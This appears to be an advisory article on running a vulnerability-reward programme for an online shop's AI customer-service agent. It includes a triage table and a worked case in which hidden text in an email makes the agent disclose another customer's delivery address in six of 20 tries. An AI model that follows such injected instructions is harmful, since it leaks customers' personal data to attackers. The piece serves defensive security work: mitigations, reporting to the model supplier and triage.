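| An email makes the agent reveal another customer's data or issue a refund | Accept as a security flaw |
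| An email makes the agent write something rude to its sender | Send to product feedback |
| The agent reveals its system prompt | Accept only if the prompt contains a password or other secret |
| The agent invents a refund policy | Send to customer service, unless an attacker can trigger a real payment |
| The agent gives dangerous instructions | Accept, and forward to the model's supplier |

A researcher opens two customer accounts. She sends an email from the first with hidden text telling an AI agent to include the delivery address from the second account's latest order. The agent does so in six of 20 attempts.

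GitHub treats a prompt injection as the user's responsibility when the user chose to feed the content to an AI tool. The shop can't use that argument, because the customer whose address leaked had no say in what the agent read. OpenAI's threshold of 50 per cent would also be too high for the shop. An attacker can send emails for almost nothing, and even if an attack works only 3 per cent of the time, 100 emails give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. For leaks and payments, the shop should accept any successful attack it can confirm. It may not need to repeat the attack, because its own logs should contain the email and the agent's reply. For less serious problems, it could reasonably ask for five successes in ten fresh attempts.

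The shop should fix the software around the model first. The order lookup should return only orders that belong to a customer who has logged in or entered a code, since an email's sender address can be forged. The shop could also copy Elastic's triage system, whose model never holds the most valuable passwords and can't act outside the company without a person's approval. Having staff approve every reply would defeat the purpose of a customer-service agent, but the shop could let the agent answer questions about delivery dates and require approval for refunds and address changes. Staff should then test the fix with the original attack and reworded versions of it.

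The model will probably still follow hidden instructions, so the shop should report that to its supplier. The report should include the model's name and version, how the shop connects to it, the location, the injected text and the success rate of six in 20. The shop should leave out customers' data and tell the researcher what it has passed on. The supplier may decide this is expected behaviour, which is another reason to fix the lookup first.

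The safe harbour should allow researchers to send test emails from their own accounts, up to a daily limit, and the shop should ask them to stop if they see anyone else's data. The shop should also check that the supplier's terms allow this kind of testing. Testing on a copy of the agent with invented customers would be safer for everyone, if the shop can afford one.

The shop also has to decide how many reports it can handle. Checking 20 reports a month at an hour each takes 20 hours. If five are valid and each takes ten hours to fix, repairs take another 50. A shop with only 30 hours a month could check every report but fix only one flaw, so its backlog would grow by four flaws a month. It would do better to start with an unpaid channel and perhaps a few invited researchers, and to add public rewards when it has more engineers.

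The figure of 20 is a guess, and a well-known company should expect far more. Sophos, a security company, has received 7,091 submissions since it opened its public programme in December 2017, and paid for 1,343 of them. Elastic used to get 600 to 850 reports a year, but received over 1,390 in the first half of 2026. A company that plans staffing from 2025 volumes would therefore probably have far too few people.
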